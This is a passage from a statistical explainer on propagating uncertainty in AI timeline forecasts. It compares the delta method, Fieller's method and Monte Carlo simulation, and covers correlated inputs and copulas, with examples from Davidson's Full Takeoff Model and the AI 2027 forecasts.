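Growth that is slower than expected shifts the date more than growth that is faster by the same amount. If the distance is exactly 6 OOMs, AI arrives 1.3 years early when growth is one standard deviation faster than expected, and 2.2 years late when it is one standard deviation slower. At two standard deviations, AI arrives 2.2 years early or 6.6 years late. The delta method misses this skew because its straight-line approximation makes the early and late errors equal.

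The skew also raises the average arrival time to about 7.1 years, compared with a median of 6.7. The terms that the delta method drops account for this difference of about 0.4 years.

If growth might be close to zero, the average arrival time may not exist. Growth rates between 0.005 and 0.01 OOMs a year are about half as likely as those between 0.01 and 0.02, because the band is half as wide, but their arrival times are twice as long. Both bands therefore add about the same amount to the average. Infinitely many such bands fit between there and zero, each half as wide as the one before, so the total has no finite limit. Franz notes that a ratio has neither an average nor a variance if its denominator is normally distributed, however unlikely values near zero are.

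In the worked example, the chance of zero or negative growth is about 1 in 35,000, and each band adds about 0.002 years. A forecaster who averages thousands of random draws will probably get a sensible-looking figure of about 7.2 years and not notice the problem. The problem becomes obvious when the denominator is often near zero. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are both centred on zero, the average of a million draws is no more reliable than a single draw.

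The forecaster's choice of distribution determines whether the average exists. With a lognormal growth rate, which can't reach zero, the average is finite and again about 7.1 years. But a lognormal also rules out the possibility that progress stops, which a forecaster may not want to do. Medians and percentiles avoid the problem, because a range with a stated probability always exists, even when the average and standard deviation do not (JCGM 2008, an earlier part of the committee's guidance).

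### The exact range

For normally distributed inputs, the forecaster can calculate the percentiles without the straight-line approximation. AI has reached the milestone after t years if total growth, g × t, is at least D. The margin g × t − D is a sum of normal quantities and so is itself normal. In the worked example, it has an average of 0.9t − 6 and a variance of 0.05t² + 2.25. The probability that AI has arrived is the probability that this margin is positive. It reaches 90% when the average margin is 1.28 standard deviations above zero:

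0.9t − 6 = 1.28 × √(0.05t² + 2.25)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation with two solutions, 10.7 years for the 90th percentile and 4.2 years for the 10th. The median is still 6.7 years, because the average margin is zero at that point.

The delta method's 80% interval, 3.7 to 9.7 years, is about the right width but too early. It contains 79% of the true probability, but 15% falls after the interval and only 6% before it, instead of 10% on each side.

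Working with logarithms removes most of this error. If D and g are lognormal, then log T = log D − log g, and the variances of the logarithms add exactly. The forecaster can therefore use the 35% relative error as the standard deviation of log T. To get the 10th and 90th percentiles, the forecaster divides and multiplies the median by 1.57, which is e raised to the power 1.28 × 0.352.

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of no arrival within 15 years |
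|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 3.7 years | 6.7 | 9.7 | 0.02% |
| Delta method on the logarithm | 4.2 years | 6.7 | 10.5 | 1.1% |
| Exact, for normal inputs | 4.2 years | 6.7 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

All three methods are adequate for the middle of the distribution. The ordinary delta method is wrong by a factor of about 100 for the chance of a very late arrival, and even the two better methods differ by a factor of two there because they assume different shapes for the inputs.

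The quadratic equation is a version of a method that the statistician Fieller published in 1940. Franz recommends it for ratios in general, including when researchers fit a line to data and estimate when it will reach a certain level, as trend-based timeline forecasts do. According to Franz's simulations, the delta method is an acceptable substitute for calculating 95% intervals if the standard deviation of the denominator is less than a third of its average. In the worked example, it is a quarter of the average, which meets this rule. The rule concerns how often the interval contains the true value, so an interval can meet it and still lie too early.

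Above that limit, the delta method's results quickly diverge from the exact ones. If the standard deviation of total growth were 0.45 OOMs a year instead of 0.224, the delta method would give an 80% range of 1.9 to 11.4 years, while the exact range would be 3.5 to 19.1 years. For a 95% range, the delta method's upper end would be 14 years and the exact one more than 300 years. Franz gives a real example from a 2002 study in which the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gives an upper limit of 498 for the ratio, while every other method Franz tried gives one below 10.

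With still more uncertainty about growth, Fieller's method gives a range with no upper limit. A forecaster then can't rule out, at the chosen level of confidence, that AI never reaches the milestone. Methods that always give a finite limit are worse, because any such method can fall short of its stated confidence by an arbitrarily large amount. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites several proofs of this.

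### When errors cancel

Suppose a forecaster builds a slow scenario for the worked example by making every input one standard deviation worse. The distance is then 7.5 OOMs and growth is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 OOMs a year, so AI arrives after 12.5 years. With every input one standard deviation better, it arrives after 3.75 years. Each input in the slow scenario is only moderately pessimistic, with a 16% chance of being worse. But the chance of AI arriving later than 12.5 years is only about 5%, because independent errors rarely all go the same way. Scenarios built like this are therefore more extreme than any of their individual inputs.

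Variances add and standard deviations do not because independent errors partly cancel, but independence is often doubtful. The National Bureau of Standards distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which shift every measurement in the same direction. If a scientist knows only the maximum size of each systematic error and not its direction, the cautious procedure is to add up the largest effects the errors could have. Combining them as if they were independent gives a narrower range but assumes that some are positive and some negative. The Bureau therefore advises scientists to state which procedure they used.

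For the worked example, adding the effects of one-standard-deviation errors in all three inputs gives 3.9 years, compared with 2.35 years for independent errors.

In Bio Anchors, the errors in the growth rates for algorithms and physical compute both made the forecast date too late, so they did not cancel. The same cautious habit could have caused both. Inputs with a shared cause are correlated, and JCGM warns that leaving out such correlations without justification can lead to wrong decisions.

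Assuming independence can also easily narrow a range by accident. A forecaster who is uncertain about a quantity by a factor of eight might split it into three parts, each uncertain by a factor of two. If the model treats the parts as independent, the combined uncertainty falls to a factor of 3.3, although the forecaster has learned nothing. Splitting a question improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows more about the parts than about the whole, or if the errors in the parts really are independent.

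### Where the formulas stop working

If the result is a weighted sum of the inputs, the formula for the variance is exact for errors of any size. Forecasts of effective compute in orders of magnitude are weighted sums when the date is fixed in advance. For other functions, JCGM requires smoothness around the central estimate and that the terms dropped from the formula be negligible.

Large errors break the second condition. In physics, measurement errors are often one part in a thousand or less, and the National Bureau of Standards checked the accuracy of its formulas for inputs whose average is at least ten times their standard deviation. In the worked example, the averages are only about four times the standard deviations, so timeline forecasters are using the method well outside the range the Bureau checked.

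The Bureau's notes identify exponential functions as a case where the formula can be badly wrong. Forecasters use an exponential function when they convert OOMs back into ordinary units. With the persistent growth error of 0.224 OOMs a year, the delta method puts the standard deviation of effective compute in ten years at about five times its median. The correct figure is about 300 billion times the median, because a few extremely fast paths dominate the calculation. Neither number is useful for planning, but the standard deviation of 2.2 OOMs describes the same uncertainty and is easy to interpret.

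The delta method can also get the spread wrong near a threshold, even when errors are moderate. Suppose growth in the worked example drops from 0.9 to 0.3 OOMs a year after seven years because companies can't keep increasing their spending. The central estimate of 6.7 years falls just before the slowdown, so the delta method gives the same spread as if there were no slowdown. But if the distance turns out to be 7.5 OOMs, the first seven years cover 6.3 of them and the remaining 1.2 take another four years. AI then arrives after 11 years, whereas the delta method's linear approximation gives 8.3. Davidson's model has a milder slowdown of this kind.

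A yes-or-no input has no slope, so a straight line can't represent a choice such as whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential in the AI 2027 timelines model. The forecaster has to calculate the distribution of dates for each case, then combine the distributions, weighting each by the probability of its case.

The formula T = D/g assumes that g is constant. It no longer holds once AI speeds up its own development, because this feedback makes growth increase as the distance shrinks.

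Forecasters can't always tell in advance whether a model is simple enough for the formulas. JCGM recommends comparing the result with a simulation, which it treats as the "gold standard" for this purpose. If the two agree as closely as the forecaster needs, the formula is good enough. In the worked example, the formula would be accurate enough for someone who needs the median to the nearest year, but not for someone who needs the chance that AI takes more than 15 years.

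## Simulating the spread with random draws

Most timeline models contain thresholds, yes-or-no inputs or feedback, so their builders use Monte Carlo simulation to find the spread of dates. They run the model thousands of times, each time with a different random set of inputs, and look at how the resulting dates are distributed. This method works for errors of any size, and the forecaster only needs to be able to run the model, not calculate its slopes.

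### The algorithm

1. Choose a distribution for each input.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Run the model with those values.
4. Record when AI reaches the milestone, or "never" if it doesn't.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Sort the results from earliest to latest and read off the percentiles.

For the worked example, with a distance of 6 OOMs and growth of 0.9 OOMs a year, the whole program is short:

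```
repeat 10,000 times:
    distance = random normal (average 6, SD 1.5)
    hardware_and_spending = random normal (average 0.4, SD 0.1)
    software = random normal (average 0.5, SD 0.2)
    growth = hardware_and_spending + software

    if distance <= 0:       years = 0
    else if growth <= 0:    years = never
    else:                   years = distance / growth

    store years

sort the stored results, with "never" last
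10th percentile = result number 1,000
median          = result number 5,000
90th percentile = result number 9,000
```

The line for zero or negative growth matters even though such draws are very rare here. Without it, the program would divide by a negative number, get an arrival date in the past, and sort that date to the front of the list instead of the back.

Apart from small random differences, the program gives the same percentiles as the exact calculation: 4.2, 6.7 and 10.7 years. Its advantage is that the forecaster can change the model without redoing any algebra. One extra line before "store years" adds the slowdown that the delta method misses, in which growth falls to a third after seven years and the remaining distance takes three times as long:

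```
    if years > 7:    years = 7 + 3 * (years - 7)
```

The median stays at 6.7 years, but the 90th percentile rises from 10.7 to 18 years and the chance that AI takes more than 15 years rises from 2% to 15%.

### How many runs are enough

Two simulations of the same model give slightly different percentiles because the random draws differ. The standard error measures this variation. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would have if the forecaster repeated the whole simulation many times. For a percentile it is approximately:

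standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N) ÷ density

Here p is the percentile written as a fraction, N is the number of runs, and the density is the share of runs that arrive per year around that percentile. At the 90th percentile of the worked example (without the slowdown), about 4.1% of runs arrive per year. With 10,000 runs, the square root is 0.003, and dividing it by 0.041 gives a standard error of 0.07 years, or less than a month.

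| Runs | Error at 10th percentile (4.2 years) | Error at median (6.7) | Error at 90th percentile (10.7) | Error at 99th percentile (17.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 years | 0.29 | 0.73 | too few runs |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Late percentiles need the most runs because few results fall in the tail and those results lie far apart.

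In a complicated model the forecaster doesn't know the density, but can estimate the error from the sorted list of results. The number of results that fall below the true 90th percentile varies from one simulation to the next, with a standard deviation of √(N × p × (1 − p)), which is 30 for 10,000 runs. The true 90th percentile therefore lies between about the 8,941st and the 9,059th result with 95% confidence. If those two dates are close enough for the forecaster's purpose, there are enough runs.

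When each run is slow, more evenly spaced draws can save time. Stanford University's *Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a project with 1,052 uncertain parameters, where plain random draws left clusters and gaps. The researchers instead used a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the space of possible inputs more evenly. Most timeline models have far fewer inputs, and plain draws are usually good enough.

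More runs reduce only the error that comes from drawing at random. Suppose software growth in the worked example is really centred on 0.3 OOMs a year, instead of the 0.5 the forecaster assumed. The correct median is then 8.6 years, but the forecaster gets 6.7 years, with a standard error of 0.03 from 10,000 runs or 0.003 from a million. Both estimates are 1.9 years too early, and nothing in the output shows the mistake.

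Running a simulation more times doesn't correct faulty equations, since every run uses them. The AI 2027 timelines model drew new inputs for each of its many runs, but titotal's main criticism was of the model's structure, which was the same in every run.

### The Full Takeoff Model's 10,000 runs

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model recalculates software, hardware, spending and automation at every time step, and each affects the others, so no simple formula gives the spread of its results. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a simulation of 10,000 runs and the program Epoch AI wrote for the model.

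Davidson drew nearly every input log-uniformly from one side or the other of his best guess. One way to do this is to pick a side by tossing a coin, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and calculate:

value = best guess × (end of the range ÷ best guess)ᵘ

Suppose the conservative, best-guess and aggressive values are 1, 2 and 8. If the coin flip gives the upper side and u is 0.5, the result is 2 × 4^0.5 = 4. Before any redrawing, the median of the input is always the best guess, however lopsided the range. Davidson also correlated some inputs, so they tend to be high or low together.

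The training requirement is the exception. Davidson drew it from a modified version of Cotra's distribution. He assumed that AGI needs ten times as much training computation as transformative AI, and he lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that it needs more computation than evolution used.

The instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, treat the conservative, best-guess and aggressive values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, so one draw in ten of each input lies outside the range from conservative to aggressive. Davidson says his draws never do. The two versions could give noticeably different tails, so people who rerun the model should check how their version makes its draws.

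### Redrawing impossible inputs

Some combinations of inputs contradict what people could already see in 2023. Davidson assumes that takeoff, from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AI that can perform 100%, takes two-thirds of the OOMs between 1% and 100%. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and AI could not yet readily do 1% of the economy's cognitive work.

If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, it was 11.5 OOMs away, and the takeoff gap can be at most about 7.7 OOMs. If it requires only 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap can be at most about 3.7 OOMs. That rules out Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs, which would mean AI was already doing more than 1% of the work.

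When the program drew such a combination, it kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs until the contradiction disappeared. Davidson didn't redraw the requirement because Cotra's distribution already reflects that nobody was close to training transformative AI, so redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice. It would also have removed many of the low requirements, and so many of the early dates. The redraws removed large gaps instead, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

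Forecasters can update an old simulation in a similar way. In the worked example, if AI has not arrived after 4.2 years, they discard the 10% of runs in which it arrived by then. The median of the remaining runs is 7.0 years from the original starting date, up from 6.7.

### What the runs gave

Davidson reports these results for the year in which AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, and for the length of takeoff from 20% to 100%:

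| Percentile | Full automation | Takeoff, tasks in the whole economy | Takeoff, tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 30.7 |

Takeoff takes longer when measured by research tasks because the measurement starts earlier. In many runs, AI automates research more easily than other work, so by the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it has already automated most research tasks and is speeding up its own development.

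The numbers in one row usually come from different runs, because Davidson sorted each column separately. Subtracting one from another is misleading. For example, the median year for 20% automation is 2038.3, exactly five years before the median year for full automation, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. To get the distribution of a difference, the program has to calculate the difference within each run and then sort the differences.

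The same runs can also be used to test other definitions of takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, this happened in 74% of the runs. A stricter version, with a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, held in 47%. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of such percentages is at most half a percentage point.

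Random error is also small for the dates. The median's position in the sorted list has a standard error of 50 runs, or half a percentile, which amounts to a few months in this part of the table. Changing the inputs moves the dates much more. *Takeoff speeds update* used Epoch AI's newer data to raise the growth of effective compute in the interactive version of the model from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, which moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which brings full automation closer. With both changes, and some allowance for slower growth later on, the date is about 2030.

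### Why best guesses gave five years and the simulation three

When Davidson ran the model once with every input at its best guess, takeoff lasted 5.0 years. In the simulation, the median was 2.9.

Redrawing explains about half of the difference, since the typical run had less distance to cover than the best-guess run.

The rest comes from runs in which research is easier to automate than other work. If AI has automated 20% of research tasks, research output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, because people can concentrate on the other 80%. In Davidson's example, AI may have automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy, so research output at the start of takeoff would be at least 1.67 times what it would be without AI. Allowing for this possibility lowered the median from about four years to about three.

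The best-guess run put full automation in 2044, close to the simulated median of 2043. A smaller gap shortens takeoff but also delays full automation, because weaker AI systems start helping with research later. Easier automation of research brings it forward, so the two effects probably partly cancelled. A forecaster who compared only the dates might have concluded that a single run was good enough for this model.

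Running a model on median inputs does not always give its median result. It does if only one input is uncertain and the result always moves in the same direction as that input, because the middle draw then produces the middle date. It also does in the worked example, because the normal distributions are symmetric, so 6 ÷ 0.9 gives the true median of 6.7 years. With several uncertain inputs and skewed distributions, the forecaster has to run the simulation to find out whether median inputs give the median result.

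Single runs with extreme inputs can also make the model's uncertainty look much larger than it is, if a reader takes them for ordinary optimistic and pessimistic cases. With a medium training requirement, Davidson's aggressive scenario gave a takeoff of 0.4 years and his conservative scenario gave one of 27 years. In the simulation, 0.4 years is close to the 1st percentile and 27 years is just below the 99th.

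### Adding up skewed delays

The difference between median inputs and the median result is easy to see in models that add up delays. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median of each stage is two years, so adding the medians gives four. But there are nine equally likely combinations, with these totals in years:

2, 3, 3, 4, **7**, 7, 8, 8, 12

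The median total is seven years. The six-year delay is unlikely in any single stage, but five of the nine combinations include it at least once.

Lognormal delays behave in the same way. The table shows the median total for independent delays with a median of one year each:

| Number of delays | Sum of the medians | Median total if each SD is a factor of two | Median total if each SD is a factor of three |
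|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 6 years | 7.2 years | 9.3 years |

Adding the medians of the delays underestimates the median total, and the error grows with the number of delays and the uncertainty in each. For six lognormal delays, each with a median of one year and a standard deviation of a factor of three, the sum of the medians is more than three years too short. Averages, unlike medians, can always be added. If the standard deviation is instead a factor of two, each delay averages 1.27 years, so the six average 7.6 years in total.

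Splitting a stage into smaller stages whose medians add up to the old median can therefore push the forecast later, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. A reader who checks a published forecast by adding up the median lengths of its stages will also usually get a date that is too early.

The benchmarks and gaps method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) starts from the date when AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between that test and a superhuman coder. Assuming no help from AI, the medians for these gaps add up to between 30 and 75 months, depending on the forecaster. If the gaps are skewed and independent, the median total is longer than the sum of the medians. The simulation handles this correctly because it draws a length for every gap and adds them up within each run.

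Critics of a model can run into the same problem. titotal mostly examined the AI 2027 curves with every input set to its central value, and acknowledges that this is only an approximation. It is still a reasonable way to look for faulty equations, since a model should give sensible results at its builders' best guesses. But the date when such a curve reaches the milestone is not necessarily the model's median date.

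### Runs that outlast the simulation

The Full Takeoff Model stops in 2100, and in about 11% of its runs AI has not reached full automation by then. The 90th percentile falls among these runs, whose dates are known only to be 2100 or later, so the table gives no exact year for it.

The unfinished runs don't affect earlier percentiles as long as they stay in the list. Deleting them would move the median from 2043 to about 2041, and counting each one as 2100 would make the average too low.

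For takeoff, Davidson counts only the runs that reach full automation before 2100, which makes takeoff look faster. For example, a run that reaches 20% automation in 2095 counts if takeoff lasts three years but not if it lasts ten. High training requirements also tend to cause both late dates and long takeoffs, so the excluded runs probably include many of the slowest.

The missing runs could raise the median only modestly, from 2.9 years to about 3.5 if takeoff were longer than the median in all of them. The upper tail is less certain. If takeoff took more than 12.5 years in every missing run, 12.5 years would be roughly the 80th percentile instead of the 90th. Both results are upper limits on the effect, since some of the missing runs may start late and then have a fast takeoff.

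An early cut-off can also hide how long the tail is. In April 2025, one benchmarks-and-gaps forecast from AI 2027 had a median of 2028 and a range from 2025 to "later than 2050". The May 2025 update had a median of 2030 and a range from 2026 to 2095. The upper end of the April range could have been 2051 or 2095, so readers can't tell how much the update changed it. Forecasters can avoid this by running the simulation longer or reporting what share of runs had not finished when it stopped.

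Some forecasts exclude possible futures before the simulation starts. Lifland and colleagues forecast dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. None of their runs contains a deliberate slowdown, so the spread of dates doesn't account for one, however many runs they do.

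## Inputs that move together

The program for the worked example draws the distance and the growth rates independently, so a long distance is as likely to come with fast growth as with slow growth. Real inputs are often correlated. For example, a surge of investment in AI would probably speed up both hardware and software. Ignoring such correlations can make the simulated spread of dates too narrow or too wide, even if the range for each input is right.

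Correlation measures the link between two inputs on a scale from −1 to +1. To calculate it, a statistician measures how far each input is above or below its average in standard deviations, multiplies the two values in every pair and averages the products. At +1, both inputs are always the same number of standard deviations from their averages, in the same direction. At −1, they are the same number away in opposite directions. Independent inputs have a correlation of 0.

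### The worked example with correlation

In the delta method's straight-line approximation, one standard deviation of extra distance delays arrival by 1.67 years, and one standard deviation of extra growth brings it forward by 1.66 years. If the two inputs are correlated, the variance gets a third term:

variance of T ≈ 1.67² + (−1.66)² + 2 × correlation × 1.67 × (−1.66)

With a correlation of −0.5, the third term is positive, and the standard deviation of the arrival time rises from 2.35 to about 2.9 years, because long distances tend to come with slow growth and each adds to the other's delay. With a correlation of +0.5, the standard deviation falls to about 1.7 years, because fast growth tends to make up for a long distance.

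Faster hardware growth and faster software growth both bring the arrival date forward, so a positive correlation between them widens the spread of arrival times. A correlation of +0.5 raises the standard deviation of total growth from 0.224 to 0.265 OOMs a year, and that of the arrival time to about 2.6 years.

The percentiles in this table come from the exact method for normal inputs:

| Correlation | SD (delta method) | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Chance of no arrival within 15 years |
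|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 years | 4.2 years | 10.7 years | 2.1% |
| Distance and total growth: +0.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 0.5% |
| Distance and total growth: −0.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 4.1% |
| The two growth rates: +0.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 3.9% |
| The two growth rates: +0.5, and each with distance: −0.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 13.0 | 6.6% |

The median is 6.7 years in every row, so a forecaster who looks only at the median won't notice a missing correlation. The chance of a very late arrival, however, triples between the first row and the last.

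In models that add up skewed delays, correlation moves the median too. AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps method draws the lengths of its gaps with a positive correlation, because the difficulties of the missing skills are probably linked. The effect is easy to see with six lognormal delays that each have a median of one year and a standard deviation of a factor of two:

| Correlation between the logarithms of the delays | 10th percentile of the total | Median | 90th percentile |
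|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 7.2 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 15 |

When the delays are independent, most runs contain at least one long delay. When they are correlated, the long delays occur together in fewer runs, so the typical run is shorter and the worst runs are much longer.

### Where correlations come from

The most obvious reason for inputs to move together is a common cause. In the Full Takeoff Model, investors and governments "wake up" to the potential of AI once it can readily automate enough tasks. Davidson guesses that the inputs to hardware research will then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run also starts to triple each year. Because one event triggers all three changes, they start together in every run, even with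 no correlation between the model's inputs. The forecaster still has to decide whether a strong response in one area makes a strong response in the others more likely.

Inputs also become correlated when the forecaster estimates them from the same data. Suppose measurements show that effective compute grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but don't show how much of this comes from software. The forecaster estimates that hardware and spending together contribute 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and attributes the rest to software. If hardware and spending contribute 0.6 instead, software contributes about 0.3. The correlation between the two estimates is about −0.9.

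A program that draws the two growth rates independently gives total growth a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the measured value. In the worked example, this raises the standard deviation of the arrival time from 1.8 to 2.8 years. Assuming independence therefore makes this forecast too wide. But the errors cancel only while both kinds of growth continue. If companies stop buying more chips, the forecast depends on software growth alone, and the full uncertainty about the split carries into it.

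The distance and the growth rate can share data as well. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model sets the training requirement by extrapolating the time horizon. Suppose the time horizon has doubled every six months while effective compute grew by 0.9 OOMs a year, so each doubling took 0.45 OOMs. If AI needs ten more doublings, the distance is 4.5 OOMs, which takes five years at 0.9 OOMs a year. If growth was really 1.2 OOMs a year, each doubling took 0.6 OOMs and the distance is 6 OOMs, which still takes five years at the higher rate. The error in the growth rate cancels completely, provided the model uses the same rate to calculate both the distance and the time needed to cover it.

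The AI Futures Project's program had a mismatch of this kind until its mid-2026 update. It estimated the effective compute behind recent progress from the growth rate that human researchers would have achieved without AI, then projected future progress with the faster rate that includes AI's help. As the project explains, this made the Automated Coder arrive too early. With 0.9 OOMs a year in the first step and 1.0 in the second, the ten doublings in the example would take 4.5 years instead of five.

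The forecaster's general optimism or pessimism about AI is harder to detect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. But someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks reveal little about the distance to human-level AI. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and the company Mechanize.

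Consistent views about AI would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that either group is biased. But if one person supplies every input, their general attitude can push all the errors in the same direction, as caution may have done in Bio Anchors. An optimist about AI would choose a short distance, fast hardware and fast software. The last row of the first table shows how this combination affects the spread.

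When several people contribute to a forecast, it is safer to run the model separately with each person's full set of inputs and then combine the dates. Pooling the answers for each input and sampling from each pool independently would pair one person's optimistic distance with another's pessimistic growth rate. These extremes would partly cancel, so the range of dates would understate how much the forecasters disagree.

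### The correlations in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson lists three correlations as the most important in his simulation:

| Inputs | Strength | Davidson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | If spending grows quickly in one area, such as software research, it will probably grow quickly in others, such as hardware research |
| Training requirement and capability gap (the distance from 20% to 100% of tasks) | Medium | If AGI needs some very costly kind of training, AI can probably do 20% of tasks with far less |
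| Training requirement and growth of investment | Medium | If AGI needs less compute, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

In the third pair, a high requirement goes with slow growth, so the correlation is negative. Like the negative correlation between distance and speed in the worked example, it makes early dates earlier and late dates later. The correlation between areas of investment does the same, because faster spending in any area brings AGI forward.

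The correlation between the requirement and the gap narrows the spread of AGI arrival dates but widens the spread of takeoff lengths. A high requirement delays AGI, but for any given requirement a wide gap brings it forward, because AI starts helping with research sooner. These two effects on the arrival date partly cancel. A high requirement and a wide gap both lengthen takeoff, so their effects on it reinforce each other.

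Davidson's single runs fit this account. When he raised the requirement from about 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 3 to 6 OOMs, the date for full automation moved by 12 years, from 2038 to 2050. Bio Anchors, which has no gap, gave dates 19 years apart for the same two requirements. The wider gap probably explains only part of the difference, since the Full Takeoff Model also has faster growth in spending. Davidson thinks AGI will arrive after 2060 only if the requirement is large and the gap is narrow. A positive correlation between the two makes that combination rarer.

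The strengths of the correlations are judgements, and Davidson doubts his own. In a footnote to the version on Open Philanthropy's website, he wrote that he had probably overestimated the correlations and so made the tails too extreme. He expects the hard limits on his inputs to partly offset this, but the offset may differ between results, because his correlations widen some spreads and narrow others. Leaving the correlations out would also have been a judgement, since it would have set them all to zero.

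### Drawing correlated inputs

To correlate two normally distributed inputs, the program builds the second draw partly from the first. These lines give the growth rates in the worked example a correlation of 0.5:

```
a = random normal (average 0, SD 1)
b = random normal (average 0, SD 1)
c = 0.5 * a + 0.866 * b

hardware_and_spending = 0.4 + 0.1 * a
software              = 0.5 + 0.2 * c
```

The factor 0.866 is √(1 − 0.5²), which keeps the standard deviation of c at 1.

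When a model has more than two inputs, the forecaster collects their correlations in a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each input. The entries must be compatible with one another. If distance has a correlation of −0.9 with both hardware growth and software growth, the two growth rates must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. No set of draws could match a matrix with a lower value, and most programs will report an error if given one.

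The number of correlations in the matrix also grows quickly. Eight inputs form 28 pairs and the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs form 528, too many for anyone to judge one by one. A forecaster can instead draw one hidden factor for each common cause, such as investment, and let it influence all the relevant inputs. If the factor accounts for half of each input's variance and pushes them all the same way, every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Correlation matrices made this way are always consistent.

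Another option is to choose inputs that are plausibly independent and calculate the correlated ones from them. Thomas Kwa does this in the model he published with METR, where he draws all his inputs independently. The model's equations use two exponents, for how strongly research output depends on labour and on compute. Kwa calculates them from their sum, which he draws between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of the sum, which he draws between 0.12 and 0.35. A larger share for labour leaves less for compute, so the exponents are negatively correlated, at about −0.65 if the distributions of the sum and the share both peak in the middle.

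#### Rank correlation and copulas

Ordinary correlation works poorly for skewed inputs. Suppose a training requirement is lognormal with a standard deviation of one OOM. The requirement and its logarithm determine each other exactly, but their correlation is only 0.16 because a few enormous values dominate the calculation. Rank correlation avoids this problem by replacing each draw with its position in the sorted list of that input's draws, then correlating the positions. The requirement and its logarithm always have the same position, so their rank correlation is 1. If the requirements in five runs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the gaps in those runs rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the rank correlation is 0.8.

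A copula is a rule for how the percentiles of several inputs go together, separate from the shape of each input. The most common one, the Gaussian copula, takes three steps:

1. Draw correlated values from a normal distribution, as in the program above.
2. Convert each value to its percentile. A value one standard deviation above the average is at the 84th percentile.
3. Look up that percentile in the input's own distribution. For AI 2027's lognormal doubling time, the 84th percentile is 7.8 months.

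Each input keeps its range and shape, whether lognormal, triangular or anything else. If the normally distributed values have a correlation of 0.5, the inputs have a rank correlation of 0.48.

The Gaussian copula's weakness is that the link fades in the tails. The table shows how often a second input is among its worst values when the first one is:

| How extreme the first input is | Independent inputs | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 |
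|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 10% | 32% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

For any correlation below 1, the chance that one input is extreme when another is falls toward zero as the extremes become rarer. This would be wrong if a rare event, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, could severely slow hardware, spending and research all at once. Student's t copula allows for such events by dividing all the normal draws in a run by the same random number, which is occasionally close to zero and makes all of them extreme. In a common version (with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation), the chance levels off at about 25%. A forecaster who can name the rare cause can model it more clearly as a yes-or-no input that changes several others.

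Yes-or-no inputs can also depend on other inputs. In some runs of the AI 2027 timelines models, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Lifland thinks this is less likely while the time horizon is short, but he first used the same probability in both of his models, even though one starts from a much shorter horizon. In May 2025 he made the probability rise with the time horizon. According to AI 2027, this moved the median about five months later in the model with the shorter starting horizon and about one month earlier in the other.

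### When the correlation is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know how two inputs are correlated can calculate the result for the extremes. In the worked example, the delta method gives a standard deviation of almost zero if distance and total growth have a correlation of +1, and 3.3 years if it is −1. If long distances don't tend to come with fast growth, the range narrows to between 2.35 and 3.3 years. If the two growth rates may also be correlated with each other, the upper limit is 3.9 years, the sum of the three separate effects.

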